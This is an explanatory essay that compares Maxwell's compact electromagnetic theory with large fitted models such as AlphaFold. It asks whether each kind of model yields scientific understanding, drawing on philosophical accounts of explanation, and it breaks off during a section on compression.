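# What makes a scientific model understandable: compact mathematical theories and large fitted models

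## Two kinds of scientific model: Maxwell's equations and AlphaFold

A scientific model represents some part of the world so that scientists can describe, predict or explain it. Mathematical models vary greatly in size. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, from the 1860s, fits on four lines and covers electric motors, radio and visible light. AlphaFold, which the company DeepMind built to work out the shapes of proteins, contains tens of millions of numbers that a computer adjusted until the outputs matched laboratory results. Both predict very well. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether both can give people an understanding of what they predict, or only a theory like Maxwell's can.

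A parameter is a number in a model that scientists set by measuring it or by fitting the model to data. Maxwell's equations are a compact theory, meaning one that can be stated in a few equations, has few free parameters, and has many consequences. AlphaFold is an example of a large fitted model. Such a model is a flexible function, usually a neural network, with thousands to billions of parameters that a computer adjusts to reproduce data.

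### Four equations and two constants

Electromagnetism concerns two fields. The electric field, E, gives the force that would act on a unit of electric charge at a given place and moment. The magnetic field, B, turns compass needles and pushes on moving charges. Two further quantities describe the matter that produces the fields: ρ is the amount of charge in a unit of volume, and J is the current, the flow of charge through a unit of area. The symbol ∇· stands for divergence, which is how much a field spreads out from a point, and ∇× for curl, which is how much it circulates around a point. The symbol ∂/∂t is a rate of change in time. In modern notation Maxwell's equations are:

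- ∇·E = ρ/ε₀ (Gauss's law). Electric field spreads out from positive charge and converges on negative charge, and more charge makes a stronger field.
- ∇·B = 0 (Gauss's law for magnetism). Magnetic field lines have no starting points or end points. Someone who cuts a bar magnet in half gets two smaller magnets, each with a north and a south pole, and never a pole on its own.
- ∇×E = −∂B/∂t (Faraday's law). A changing magnetic field produces an electric field that circulates around it. Generators work this way: a turning magnet drives a current around a coil.
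- ∇×B = μ₀J + μ₀ε₀ ∂E/∂t (the Ampère–Maxwell law). An electric current produces a magnetic field that circulates around it, and so does a changing electric field.

Maxwell used twenty equations. The engineer Oliver Heaviside condensed them into four in the 1880s. Some of the brevity comes from the vector notation, because the four equations become eight when written out along the three directions of space.

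E, B, ρ and J vary from place to place and from problem to problem. Only ε₀ and μ₀ are the same everywhere, and the theory doesn't determine their values, so physicists had to find such numbers by experiment. The electric constant ε₀, about 8.854 × 10⁻¹² farads per metre, fixes how strong a field a given charge produces. The magnetic constant μ₀, about 1.257 × 10⁻⁶ newtons per ampere squared, does the same for currents. Together they give the speed of light, which the definition of the metre now fixes exactly, so only one of them still needs measuring.

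Two parameters are very few for a theory with this range, though the count slightly understates what is needed in practice. An engineer who applies the equations to glass or iron normally also has to measure the electric and magnetic properties of those materials. A separate rule, F = q(E + v×B), gives the force on a charge q moving with velocity v, and so connects the fields to what instruments register. This rule adds no further universal constant.

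### How a model gets its numbers

Fitting is easiest to see with a straight line. Suppose someone hangs loads of 100, 200 and 300 grams from a spring and measures its length as 12, 14 and 17 centimetres. A natural model is

length = a × load + b,

with the load in hundreds of grams. The parameter a is how far the spring stretches for each extra hundred grams, and b is the length of the spring with nothing on it.

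The line with a = 2 and b = 10 passes through the readings for 100 and 200 grams but misses the one for 300 by a centimetre. The usual way to score a line, called least squares, is to add up the squares of the misses, so this line scores 1. The line with a = 2.5 and b = 9.33 misses all three readings by a little and scores 0.17. No straight line has a lower score, so these are the fitted values of a and b.

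For a line there is a formula that gives the best values at once. Complicated models generally have no such formula and a computer has to search. The standard search is gradient descent. The program starts from some values, calculates for each parameter how the score would change if that parameter rose slightly, and then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the score. In symbols, each parameter w becomes

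w − η ∂L/∂w,

where L is the score (the "loss") and η is a small step size. From a = 2 and b = 10, with η = 0.01, a single step leads to a = 2.06 and b = 10.02, and the score drops from 1 to 0.67. A thousand or so further steps bring the line very close to the best one.

Neural networks are far more flexible than lines, but the way of fitting them is the same. A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed bent function. One common choice turns negative totals into zero:

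output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

The outputs of one layer serve as inputs to the next, and the weights and constants are the parameters. The bend allows a large enough network to approximate almost any smooth relation between inputs and outputs; without it, any number of layers would amount to another straight-line function. In the spring model, *a* describes the spring, and someone could check it with a ruler, but a single weight deep inside a network usually can't be interpreted this way.

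Flexible models are prone to overfitting, which means matching chance variations in the data so closely that predictions on new cases get worse. A parabola has three parameters, so it can pass exactly through all three spring readings. But for a load of 600 grams it gives 32 centimetres, while the line gives about 24. If the spring really stretches in proportion to its load, the parabola has followed the errors in the readings.

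### AlphaFold 2

Proteins are chains of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds. In the cell, the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein can do. In his talk *How is AI impacting science?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) explains that genome sequencing reveals the order of the amino acids for a few cents, while finding the shape by experiment routinely takes months.

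Calculating a protein's shape from its sequence had been an open problem for more than fifty years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the AlphaFold 2 paper, describes two approaches that earlier researchers had tried. One group looked for clues in the evolutionary history of proteins. The other simulated the physical forces between the atoms, which was appealing in theory, but the simulations required too much computation even for moderate-sized proteins, and accurate enough models of the physics were hard to produce. Physics does apply to protein folding, but it was difficult to use it to work out the shape of any particular protein.

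AlphaFold 2 takes an amino acid sequence, predicts the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen, and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. It has 93 million parameters, compared with two in Maxwell's equations. That is modest for a neural network, and *FastFold* (2022), a paper on speeding up the training, describes the model as small. AlphaFold 2 was trained mainly on structures that experimenters had deposited since the 1970s in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Nielsen puts their number at roughly 170,000. The model therefore has about 550 parameters per structure, although one structure can supply the positions of thousands of atoms.

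AlphaFold also gets much of its information from sequences whose structures nobody knows. For each new protein, it searches databases for similar sequences, which probably belong to evolutionary relatives such as the same protein in another species. One of these databases covers about 2.2 billion sequences. Sometimes two amino acids that are far apart along the chain tend to change together across the relatives. A likely reason is that the two touch in the folded protein, so a mutation in one survives only if the other changes to preserve the shape. Such pairs are clues to which parts of the chain lie close together. AlphaFold's accuracy falls substantially when it has fewer than about 30 relatives to compare.

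The network built by Jumper and colleagues holds two tables of numbers. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the chain. The other has an entry for every pair of positions and comes to encode how those two positions are arranged relative to each other in space. Forty-eight successive blocks of the network revise both tables and pass information between them. The distances between any three points must be able to form a triangle, so the network updates its entry for positions i and j partly from its entries for i and k and for k and j. A final module then treats each amino acid as a free-floating rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module shifts and rotates them into place. The system feeds the result back in and repeats the whole process several times.

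Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent so that predicted atom positions move towards the experimental ones. The team also trained the network to fill in hidden parts of the related sequences, and retrained it partly on the most confident of its own predictions for about 350,000 proteins without known structures. AlphaFold's structures have hydrogen bonds, the weak attractions that hold much of a folded protein together, in the right places, even though the team did not give the network a formula for them. The design is somewhere between a blank function and a physical theory, because the team biased the network towards geometrically sensible answers and had it learn the rest from the data.

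The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994, provides better evidence of AlphaFold's accuracy than a good fit to the training structures, which could reflect overfitting. The organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose experimental structures are not yet public, so no model can have been fitted to the answers. In the fourteenth round, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the position of the protein's backbone with a median error of 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), which is less than the width of a carbon atom, about 1.4 ångströms. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

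### Protein prediction in 2026

Predictions for single proteins now have little room to improve. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, found almost no improvement between the 2022 and 2024 rounds, probably because most predictions already match experiments to within experimental error. The *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* found no case in the 2024 round where the entrants had got a protein's overall fold wrong. DeepMind has since dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold team. Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, links the decision to the system having largely done what the company built it to do.

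Harder related problems remain: proteins that bind to each other or to drugs, proteins that switch between shapes, and RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds. In its aims for the seventeenth round, CASP (2026) named immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to its target, as a major area of failure for current methods.

Several groups reported progress on these problems during the year. In February Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind, announced a system more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2, on a difficult test involving proteins and small drug-like molecules. In May the research institute Biohub released ESMFold2, which outperforms AlphaFold 3 on complexes of interacting proteins, including antibodies. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that Biohub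 used it to predict 1.1 billion structures. At the CASP meeting in Rome in late November, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including one for immune complexes. According to the Xinhua report *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), their system runs several prediction engines side by side and picks the best candidate structure.

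The gains have come from more data, better networks and combinations of methods, sometimes including physical simulation. None of this amounts to a short theory of protein folding, though some of the builders think their models contain something like a theory. The core hypothesis of Biohub (2026) is that a network trained on the sequences of all life will learn the rules by which proteins fold, interact and function.

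### Prediction, explanation and understanding

To judge whether such a model explains anything, we need to distinguish three things that people often conflate in ordinary speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) uses the example of a metal bar that begins to rust. Suppose a warehouse keeper has noticed over the years that iron bars near the door turn brown within a month and bars at the back do not. The keeper can predict which bars will rust, and may never be wrong, without knowing why they rust.

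To explain something is to show why it happens. An iron bar near a door rusts because iron reacts with oxygen when water is present, and the air near the door is damp. The philosopher Carl Hempel regarded an explanation of this sort as an argument. Its premises are the conditions (the damp air, the iron) and a general law that connects them with rust, and its conclusion is that the bar will rust. Other philosophers hold that the causal process itself explains the rust, and that the argument at most describes that process.

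Understanding is what a person gains from grasping the explanation. A keeper who has grasped it can work out what would happen in cases that never came up in the warehouse. For instance, a coat of paint would protect the bars by the door, and a gold bar would be safe there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Nozick said roughly that explanation shows a thing's actual connections with other things, while understanding places it in a network of possibilities. Accounts differ on whether understanding is something a person possesses, a skill, or both, but it is more than a feeling. Hempel was wary of the notion because bad explanations can also satisfy people, as conspiracy theories often do.

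Given a protein's amino acid sequence, AlphaFold predicts the protein's shape and provides a measure of confidence, but its output doesn't include an explanation of why the chain takes that shape. The predictions could still be a good starting point for someone looking for that explanation.

### Three answers about AlphaFold

In *Michael Nielsen*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, host Dwarkesh Patel asked whether AlphaFold is the same kind of thing as a theory like general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. General relativity comes down to some equations, and it explains facts that Einstein did not build it to fit, such as a slow rotation of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory gets wrong by 43 arcseconds a century. A theory's reach is its success on problems it was not made to solve. Patel did not expect similar reach from AlphaFold, whose contents are spread over about 100 million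 parameters that people cannot interpret.

Nielsen had already described AlphaFold as mainly a story about data: decades of laboratory work, costing several billion dollars, with a model fitted at the end for a tiny fraction of the total. On whether the model explains anything, he gave three possible answers:

1. It does not. On the classic view, a scientific explanation consists of deep principles with as few free parameters as possible, and AlphaFold looks nothing like that. It may be a helpful model, but it isn't an explanation. Nielsen called this the conservative position.
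2. It contains small explanations that people can dig out. Researchers could examine the network's inner workings, find a part that does something intelligible, and learn a principle from it. AlphaFold itself would then be a source of explanations. Nielsen thought this had already happened to some extent in chess, where the world's top player, Magnus Carlsen, seems to have borrowed strategies from the program AlphaZero.
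3. It is a new kind of object, and people should take it seriously as an explanation. Nielsen compared it to a hundred-page equation. In 1920 anyone who met one gave up, whereas today a physicist can hand it to algebra software and carry on, sometimes to a simple result. Large models may be similar, because scientists can now do things with them, such as merging them or distilling them into smaller ones.

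Nielsen found the last possibility the most interesting, but he didn't claim to know it was right, and he conceded that nobody yet really understands what to do with such models. Someone could also hold more than one of his answers, for example by denying that AlphaFold is an explanation as it stands but still expecting to extract explanations from it.

All three assume that whether a model is understandable depends on what kind of object it is or what it contains. Some philosophers hold instead that understanding depends on what scientists can do with a model and how much evidence connects it to the phenomenon. On that view, being short gives Maxwell's equations no automatic advantage. A student who can recite all four but can't work out what happens when a magnet moves through a coil does not understand electromagnetism. A biologist with good independent evidence about how a protein folds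 might come to understand the folding partly through a network whose weights nobody can interpret.

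## The case that explaining means finding a connected mathematical structure

Nielsen's first answer about AlphaFold, that it predicts without explaining, rests on an old idea of explanation. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he illustrated the idea with Isaac Newton's theory of gravity, which accounted for the orbits of the planets, the curved paths of thrown objects and the tides, three subjects that had seemed unrelated. On this view, explaining a fact means deriving it from a small set of principles that also yield many other facts. The principles should be connected, so that changing one disrupts the rest.

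Maxwell's theory is probably the best argument for this view, because one derivation shows how the parts of a theory can constrain each other. The derivation starts from a contradiction in the laws of electricity and gives the speed of light.

### The missing term in Ampère's law

Before Maxwell, physicists related magnetic fields to currents by Ampère's law:

∇×B = μ₀J.

Ampère's law lacks the last term of the modern equation, μ₀ε₀ ∂E/∂t. It works well for steady currents, but it fails when charge builds up somewhere or drains away.

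Electric charge doesn't appear from nothing or vanish. If the charge in some region falls, a current must have carried it out. In symbols, conservation of charge is

∇·J = −∂ρ/∂t.

Taking the divergence of both sides of Ampère's law gives ∇·J = 0, because the divergence of a curl is always zero. This would mean that as much current leaves every region as enters it, so the amount of charge in a region could never change. But it does change when a capacitor is charged. A capacitor is a pair of metal plates with a gap between them, and charge builds up on one plate because current runs along the wire to it and stops there.

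Fowler, in *Maxwell’s Equations*, retells an example from the physicist Richard Feynman that makes the conflict easier to see. Someone injects a small blob of charge into the middle of a large block of conducting jelly, and the charge spreads out evenly in all directions. Current flows up through a horizontal ring above the blob, so Ampère's law requires a magnetic field that circulates around the ring. But the arrangement looks the same from every side, so any magnetic field would have to point straight towards or away from the centre, and ∇·B = 0 rules out both. The magnetic field must therefore be zero, so Ampère's law gives the wrong answer.

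In both examples the electric field changes while the charge moves, which suggests adding a term proportional to ∂E/∂t. The University of Texas at Austin's *Displacement Current* tries this with an unknown constant λ:

∇×B = μ₀J + λ ∂E/∂t.

Taking the divergence again gives

0 = μ₀ ∇·J + λ ∂(∇·E)/∂t.

Gauss's law allows us to replace ∇·E with ρ/ε₀, and conservation of charge allows us to replace ∇·J with −∂ρ/∂t. The result is

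0 = (λ/ε₀ − μ₀) ∂ρ/∂t.

This holds for every possible movement of charge only if λ = μ₀ε₀. Two constants from elsewhere in the theory therefore determine the strength of the new effect, so nobody has to measure it.

Maxwell called ε₀ ∂E/∂t the displacement current, although no charge crosses the gap. If the capacitor's plates have area A and carry charge Q, the field between them is Q/(ε₀A). The total displacement current across the gap is then ε₀A ∂E/∂t = dQ/dt, which equals the ordinary current in the wire. In the jelly, the displacement current exactly cancels the ordinary current, so there is no magnetic field.

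The effect was far too small to notice at the time. By the Texas estimate, a capacitor discharging from 100 volts in a tenth of a second produces a magnetic field about a billionth as strong as the Earth's. Someone fitting a flexible function to the electrical measurements of the 1850s would have had no reason to include the term.

### From electricity to light

In empty space there are no charges or currents, and two of the equations become

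∇×E = −∂B/∂t and ∇×B = μ₀ε₀ ∂E/∂t.

Each field produces the other as it changes. To combine the two, take the rate of change of the second equation and substitute the first:

μ₀ε₀ ∂²E/∂t² = ∇×(∂B/∂t) = −∇×(∇×E).

A standard identity says that ∇×(∇×E) = ∇(∇·E) − ∇²E, where ∇² adds up the second derivatives along the three directions of space. Gauss's law makes ∇·E zero where there is no charge, so what remains is

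∇²E = μ₀ε₀ ∂²E/∂t².

This is a wave equation. Take any shape f(x − vt), which slides along the x direction at speed v without changing its form. Differentiating it twice with respect to x gives f″, and differentiating it twice with respect to time gives v²f″. The shape therefore satisfies the equation if 1 = μ₀ε₀v², or

v = 1/√(μ₀ε₀).

Similar steps give the same speed for the magnetic field. Without Maxwell's term, the right side of the wave equation would be zero, and there would be no waves.

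The modern values of the constants give μ₀ε₀ ≈ 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁷ and v ≈ 3.00 × 10⁸ metres per second, the speed of light. The measurements of Maxwell's day could test this relation, but the modern values can't, because it is built into today's system of units.

In 1856 Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch compared two units of charge. Physicists defined one by the force between charges at rest and the other by the magnetic effect of currents. The ratio of the two units is a speed, and in modern notation it is 1/√(μ₀ε₀). Weber and Kohlrausch found it by charging a capacitor of known capacity to a known voltage and then discharging it through an instrument that measured the magnetic effect. As Maxwell remarked in 1865, they used light only "to see the instruments". He set their result beside three values for the speed of light:

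| Measurement | Method | Metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| Weber and Kohlrausch | Ratio of electrical units | 310,740,000 |
| Hippolyte Fizeau | Timing light over a measured path | 314,858,000 |
| Léon Foucault | Rotating mirror | 298,000,000 |
| Astronomers | Apparent shift of the stars due to the Earth's motion | 308,000,000 |

The electrical value is 1.3% below Fizeau's and 4.3% above Foucault's, which was the more accurate of the two. Maxwell had first found an even closer match. In an 1861 letter to Michael Faraday, excerpted in Today in Science History, he gave 193,088 miles per second for his waves and 193,118 for Fizeau's light. That match was partly luck, since he later printed a higher figure for Fizeau, and the electrical value was almost 4% too high. But Maxwell had worked out his formula before he saw Weber's number, and it would be a strange coincidence for measurements made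 with a capacitor and a rotating mirror to agree even to within a few per cent.

The theory also led to further results. Maxwell showed that the waves vibrate at right angles to their direction of travel, as polarised light does, and that good conductors should be opaque. Heinrich Hertz produced and detected radio waves in the late 1880s, about 25 years after Maxwell's prediction. Sorensen (2011), in *Classical Electrodynamics*, calls the equations Einstein's key to special relativity. Einstein's 1905 paper begins with a magnet and a loop of wire. If the magnet moves, the changing magnetic field produces an electric field that drives a current. If the loop moves instead, there is no electric field, and a magnetic force drives the same current. Einstein took this as a sign that only relative motion matters.

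Some of the theory's consequences needed more physics to match measurements. Maxwell derived a relation between how much a material bends light and how it responds to a steady electric field. For water, the steady-field value gives a refractive index of about 9, but the measured index is 1.33 because water molecules can't turn fast enough to follow the vibrations of light.

### How Maxwell reached the term

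Maxwell arrived at the displacement current through a mechanical model in 1861 and 1862, as Longair (2015) describes in *‘…a paper …I hold to be great guns’*. Textbooks often attribute the discovery to logic instead. The University of Cambridge's *Electrodynamics*, for example, has Maxwell making it "by pure thought alone" after noticing the inconsistency.

Maxwell imagined space full of rotating tubes of fluid, whose spin represented the magnetic field. Neighbouring tubes that turned the same way would rub against each other, so he put small "idle wheels" between them, as an engineer might between gears. The wheels were particles of electricity. In a conductor they could travel and carry a current, but in an insulator or empty space an electric field could only push them slightly out of place. They sprang back when the field disappeared. The wheels moved while the field was changing, and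 Maxwell counted this movement as a current. A springy medium also carries waves, so he calculated their speed.

Maxwell admitted that the arrangement was "somewhat awkward" and did not claim that it existed in nature. His 1865 paper kept the equations but dropped the wheels. The derivation from conservation of charge is therefore a later reconstruction rather than how Maxwell discovered the term, but it shows why the term belongs in the theory, which is what matters for the view in question.

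### Friedman: fewer facts to accept

*Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (Friedman, 1974) begins by rejecting some popular answers to the question of why such a derivation gives people understanding. An explanation must do more than lead us to expect the fact, since a falling barometer leads people to expect a storm without explaining it. Nor does an explanation have to reduce strange things to familiar ones. Physicists explain the reflection of light, which everybody has seen, by electromagnetic waves, which are much stranger. And most people are familiar with refrigerators without understanding them.

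Friedman also considered the idea that standards of understanding change over time. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson had described theories as starting out as "black boxes" that people use only to calculate. They become "grey boxes" as their predictions succeed, and finally "glass boxes" that people treat as models of clarity. Friedman agreed that the history of science offers a lot of support for this, but he still wanted a single sense in which the theories of Newton, Maxwell, Einstein and Bohr all produce understanding.

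Friedman proposed that science adds to our understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept as given. For example, the theory that gases consist of moving molecules accounts for how their pressure varies, how fast they diffuse and how much heat they absorb, so one assumption replaces several separate laws. The assumption may have no explanation itself, and critics say that science then only swaps one mystery for another. On Friedman's account, people still gain because they are left with fewer mysteries.

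Maxwell's derivation fits this view well. Before it, scientists had to accept the speed of light and the ratio of the two electrical units as separate facts, but afterwards they had to accept only one. The sideways vibration of light also stopped being a separate fact, because it follows from ∇·E = 0.

Facts are hard to count. "Metals expand when heated, and planets move in ellipses" is a single sentence that implies both laws but explains neither. Friedman therefore counted only facts that people can accept independently of one another. Roughly, two facts are independent if someone could have enough evidence for one without having enough for the other. By this count, the sentence about metals and planets still contains two facts.

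In *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), Kitcher credits Friedman's essay with redirecting his thinking, but in a 1976 paper he had already found a serious problem with the counting. Under Friedman's formal definition, only a law that cannot be split into independently acceptable parts can explain anything. But many good explanations combine several independent laws. To explain how the pressure of a gas changes when it expands without gaining or losing heat, a physicist needs both the gas law and conservation of energy. Maxwell's theory would fail the same test, because the derivation of the speed of light uses Gauss's law and Faraday's law, which rest on different experiments. The definition can be amended to meet this objection, but the notion of independent acceptance has its own problems.

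### Kitcher: the same argument again and again

Kitcher's solution, set out in 1981 and developed in 1989, was to count patterns of argument instead of facts. An argument pattern is a template with blanks and instructions for filling them in. One pattern from Newton's mechanics is to find the force on a body, set it equal to mass times acceleration, and solve for the body's position at each moment. We can fill in the blanks for a planet, a pendulum or a cannonball.

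Maxwell's theory supplies a similar pattern, which is to state the charges, currents and materials, put them into the four equations, solve for the fields, and work out the forces. An engineer designing an antenna and a physicist asking why metals are shiny follow the same steps. All four equations can appear in this one pattern, even though each has its own evidence.

According to Kitcher, a derivation explains its conclusion if it follows a pattern in the set that best unifies what scientists accept. The best set uses few patterns to reach many conclusions, and its patterns are stringent, meaning they tightly restrict what can fill their blanks. Such a set reduces the number of kinds of fact that people have to accept as given. One weakness is that the account has no fixed rule for weighing these virtues against each other, so it may not be clear whether a smaller set of patterns is better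 than a more stringent one. Description length, which measures everything in bits, is one attempt at a common scale.

### Deutsch: explanations that are hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that bad explanations are easy to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Persephone has to spend part of every year in the underworld, which saddens her mother, who makes the crops grow. The story would account for winter just as well with different gods, or with a desire for revenge in place of the marriage contract that binds Persephone. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere gets more direct sunlight for half of the year. This explanation is hard to vary because changing the tilt also changes the length of the days and the height of the sun at noon. It also has reach, since it applies to the seasons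 on other planets.

We can test Maxwell's theory the same way. The electric field of a point charge gets weaker with the square of the distance. Suppose the exponent were 2.1 instead of 2. The total field passing through a sphere around the charge is the strength of the field times the sphere's area, or

(constant/r²·¹) × 4πr²,

which shrinks as the sphere grows. Gauss's law requires the total to be the same for every sphere that contains the charge, so the law fails. The repair of Ampère's law depended on Gauss's law, and so did the wave equation. A small change to one exponent breaks both derivations.

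This makes the theory look almost impossible to vary, but that isn't quite true. In the 1930s the physicist Alexandru Proca found equations that describe electromagnetism if photons, the particles of light, have a mass m. They use the potentials φ and A, two quantities from which physicists can calculate E and B. With κ = mc/ħ, where c is the limiting speed for all signals and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, the two equations that change are:

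- ∇·E = ρ/ε₀ − κ²φ
- ∇×B = μ₀J + μ₀ε₀ ∂E/∂t − κ²A

Taking the divergence of the second equation shows that charge is still conserved, provided that ∇·A + (1/c²) ∂φ/∂t = 0. Proca's theory requires this condition, but it is optional in Maxwell's because, as Fowler explains, different potentials can describe the same fields and physicists may pick ones that satisfy it. Proca's theory is consistent for any mass and becomes Maxwell's when m = 0.

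Only measurement can distinguish the two. If photons had mass, the potential of a charge would fall off as e^(−κr)/r instead of 1/r, and light of different frequencies would travel through empty space at slightly different speeds. In 1971 Edwin Williams, James Faller and Henry Hill looked for a voltage inside a charged metal shell, which should be zero if the inverse-square law is exact. They found that the exponent differs from 2 by no more than a few parts in 10¹⁶. Measurements of magnetic fields in the solar wind set stricter limits on the photon's mass. The Particle Data Group, which compiles the measured properties of particles, gives an upper limit of about 10⁻¹⁸ electronvolts, or 2 × 10⁻⁵⁴ kilograms. With a mass that small, the inverse-square law would hold almost perfectly up to distances approaching that between the Earth and the Sun.

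Conservation of charge allows another variation, because it fixes only the divergence of the term that Maxwell added. If the term contained only the part of the electric field that spreads out from charges, and not the part that circulates, charge would still be conserved but there would be no light. Physicists use this version, known as the Darwin approximation, to simulate slow-moving plasmas, but it fails as a complete theory because it excludes radio waves.

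So being hard to vary is a matter of degree, even for Maxwell's equations. Deutsch could reply that a photon mass doesn't help explain anything we have observed, which is a good reason to leave it out. It also matters that Proca's theory has only one extra number to adjust. Changing that number changes both the force between charges and the speed of light, by amounts a physicist can calculate.

Changing one weight in a network is usually very different. Raising one of AlphaFold's 93 million weights by 1% would probably change its predictions too little for anyone to notice. It wouldn't create a contradiction, because no equation determines that weight from the others. In a network of the simple units described earlier, even doubling a unit's constant and all its incoming weights leaves the outputs exactly the same if its outgoing weights are halved.

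In 2024, however, Mengxia Yu and colleagues found that setting a single weight to zero could stop some large language models from producing sensible text. This shows that those models relied on the weight, but nobody could have derived its value from a principle the way we derived λ = μ₀ε₀.

### Unification that doesn't explain

One worry about all these accounts is that unification can be too easy. Kitcher considered the pattern "God wants it to be so; whatever God wants happens; therefore it is so", which can be used to derive every fact. He answered that the pattern isn't stringent, because "it" can stand for anything.

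AlphaFold is a harder case because it seems to do well by Kitcher's criteria. Its predictions fit a single pattern, "this protein has sequence S; the network assigns shape F(S) to that sequence; therefore the protein has shape F(S)". The pattern covers hundreds of millions of proteins and is very stringent, since each sequence leads to one shape. A defender of compact theories can reply that people have to accept every fitted number in F as given. That seems right in spirit, but it means counting what is inside a pattern as well as the patterns themselves. The defender can also point out that a physical theory of folding would cover how quickly a protein folds and what happens when it gets hot, while F does not.

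Unification handles irrelevant premises better. Suppose a magician casts a spell on some table salt. All "hexed" salt dissolves in water, so we can derive that this sample will dissolve, but the spell doesn't explain why. Chemists already have a pattern that covers salt with or without a spell, so a separate pattern for hexed salt adds nothing.

The direction of explanation causes more trouble. When the sun is 45° above the horizon, a ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow. The height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines together explain the length of the shadow. We can use the same mathematics to calculate the height of the pole from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Kitcher traces this challenge to Sylvain Bromberger, who raised it in the 1960s against Hempel's account of explanation.

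Kitcher replied that we already explain the sizes of objects by how they came about, for example through a builder's plans or a tree's growth. This pattern works for objects that cast no shadow, including those in the dark. If we added a pattern that derived heights from shadows, we would have an extra pattern without reaching any new conclusions.

This doesn't work everywhere, though it may work for flagpoles. In 1992 the philosopher Eric Barnes pointed out that Newton's laws let us calculate the past positions of the planets from their future positions as easily as the other way round. The two patterns of calculation unify equally well, but we don't think the future explains the past. Maxwell's equations have the same problem. They allow waves that spread out from an antenna and also waves that arrive from all sides and converge on it. The four equations don't determine whether the current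 in the antenna explains the wave or the wave explains the current.

Many philosophers conclude that an explanation has to identify causes, and that deriving a fact from a few principles isn't enough. Kitcher took the opposite view, that our idea of what causes what comes from our best explanations. The examples seem to favour his critics, since a child can know that the pole causes the shadow without having compared any systems of argument. A supporter of compact theories can accept this and add causal direction as a further requirement, but then has to admit that compactness isn't sufficient.

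The philosopher Margaret Morrison based her objection on Maxwell's own work. In *Unifying Scientific Theories* (2000), she argued that unifying phenomena and explaining them are different achievements, and that achieving one can weaken the other. After he gave up the idle wheels, Maxwell relied on a method from the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, which describes a mechanical system by its energy and leaves out how its parts fit together. Maxwell later compared such a system to a belfry in which the ringers can see only the ropes. By pulling the ropes, they can work out how the whole system will respond without learning what machinery is above the ceiling.

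The method applies to so many systems because it ignores their physical mechanisms. But Maxwell and his contemporaries thought that explaining electromagnetism meant describing its mechanism. They wanted to know what was being displaced in a displacement current, and they couldn't learn this from the later theory. According to Morrison, the same feature that allowed Maxwell to unify light and electricity also prevented the theory from explaining how either worked.

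The usual reply is that Maxwell's contemporaries were asking for the wrong kind of explanation. Longair quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought that the theory becomes simple only when people stop looking for mechanical models and treat the fields as basic. Hertz, Lorentz and Einstein did so, and few physicists today feel that anything is missing. The theory also explains some things without a mechanical model, including why light travels at the speed it does. Morrison's example therefore shows that a unified theory can leave out an explanation scientists want, but not that it explains nothing.

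But Dyson's reply also weakens any argument that uses Maxwell against AlphaFold. It suggests that Hanson was at least partly right that a theory can become an example of clarity as scientists get used to it. Biologists might one day stop asking for a short list of equations, as physicists stopped asking for a mechanism.

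## Is understanding a matter of compression?

Kitcher had no common unit for weighing the virtues of a set of argument patterns against each other. Computer science has such a unit, the bit, which is a single choice between 0 and 1. A theory compresses observations if it lets us write them down in fewer bits, and some philosophers think that understanding something consists in having a compressed description of it. This view seems to favor compact theories, since a few equations that yield thousands of results are an extreme case of compression, although neural networks can compress data too.

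### Counting in bits

In the 1960s the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed measuring the complexity of a string of symbols by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very low complexity, because a short program can print "01" 500,000 times. The record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

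Switching programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, because a program written in one language can run in another with an added interpreter, whose length doesn't depend on the string. A more serious difficulty is that no general method can find the shortest program.

Statisticians therefore use a more practical measure, the two-part description length, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978:

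L(H) + L(D | H).

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis H, and L(D | H) is the number needed to state the data D to someone who already has H. The best hypothesis is the one with the smallest L(H) + L(D | H).

Suppose a camera records, to the nearest millimetre, how far a dropped ball has fallen after each tenth of a second. The readings below are invented. The third column gives the distance calculated from the law of fall, gt²/2, with g = 9.81 metres per second squared.

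| Time (s) | Reading (mm) | Law (mm) | Difference (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51 | 49 | +2 |
| 0.2 | 195 | 196 | −1 |
| 0.3 | 441 | 441 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 788 | 785 | +3 |
| 0.5 | 1,224 | 1,226 | −2 |
| 0.6 | 1,767 | 1,766 | +1 |
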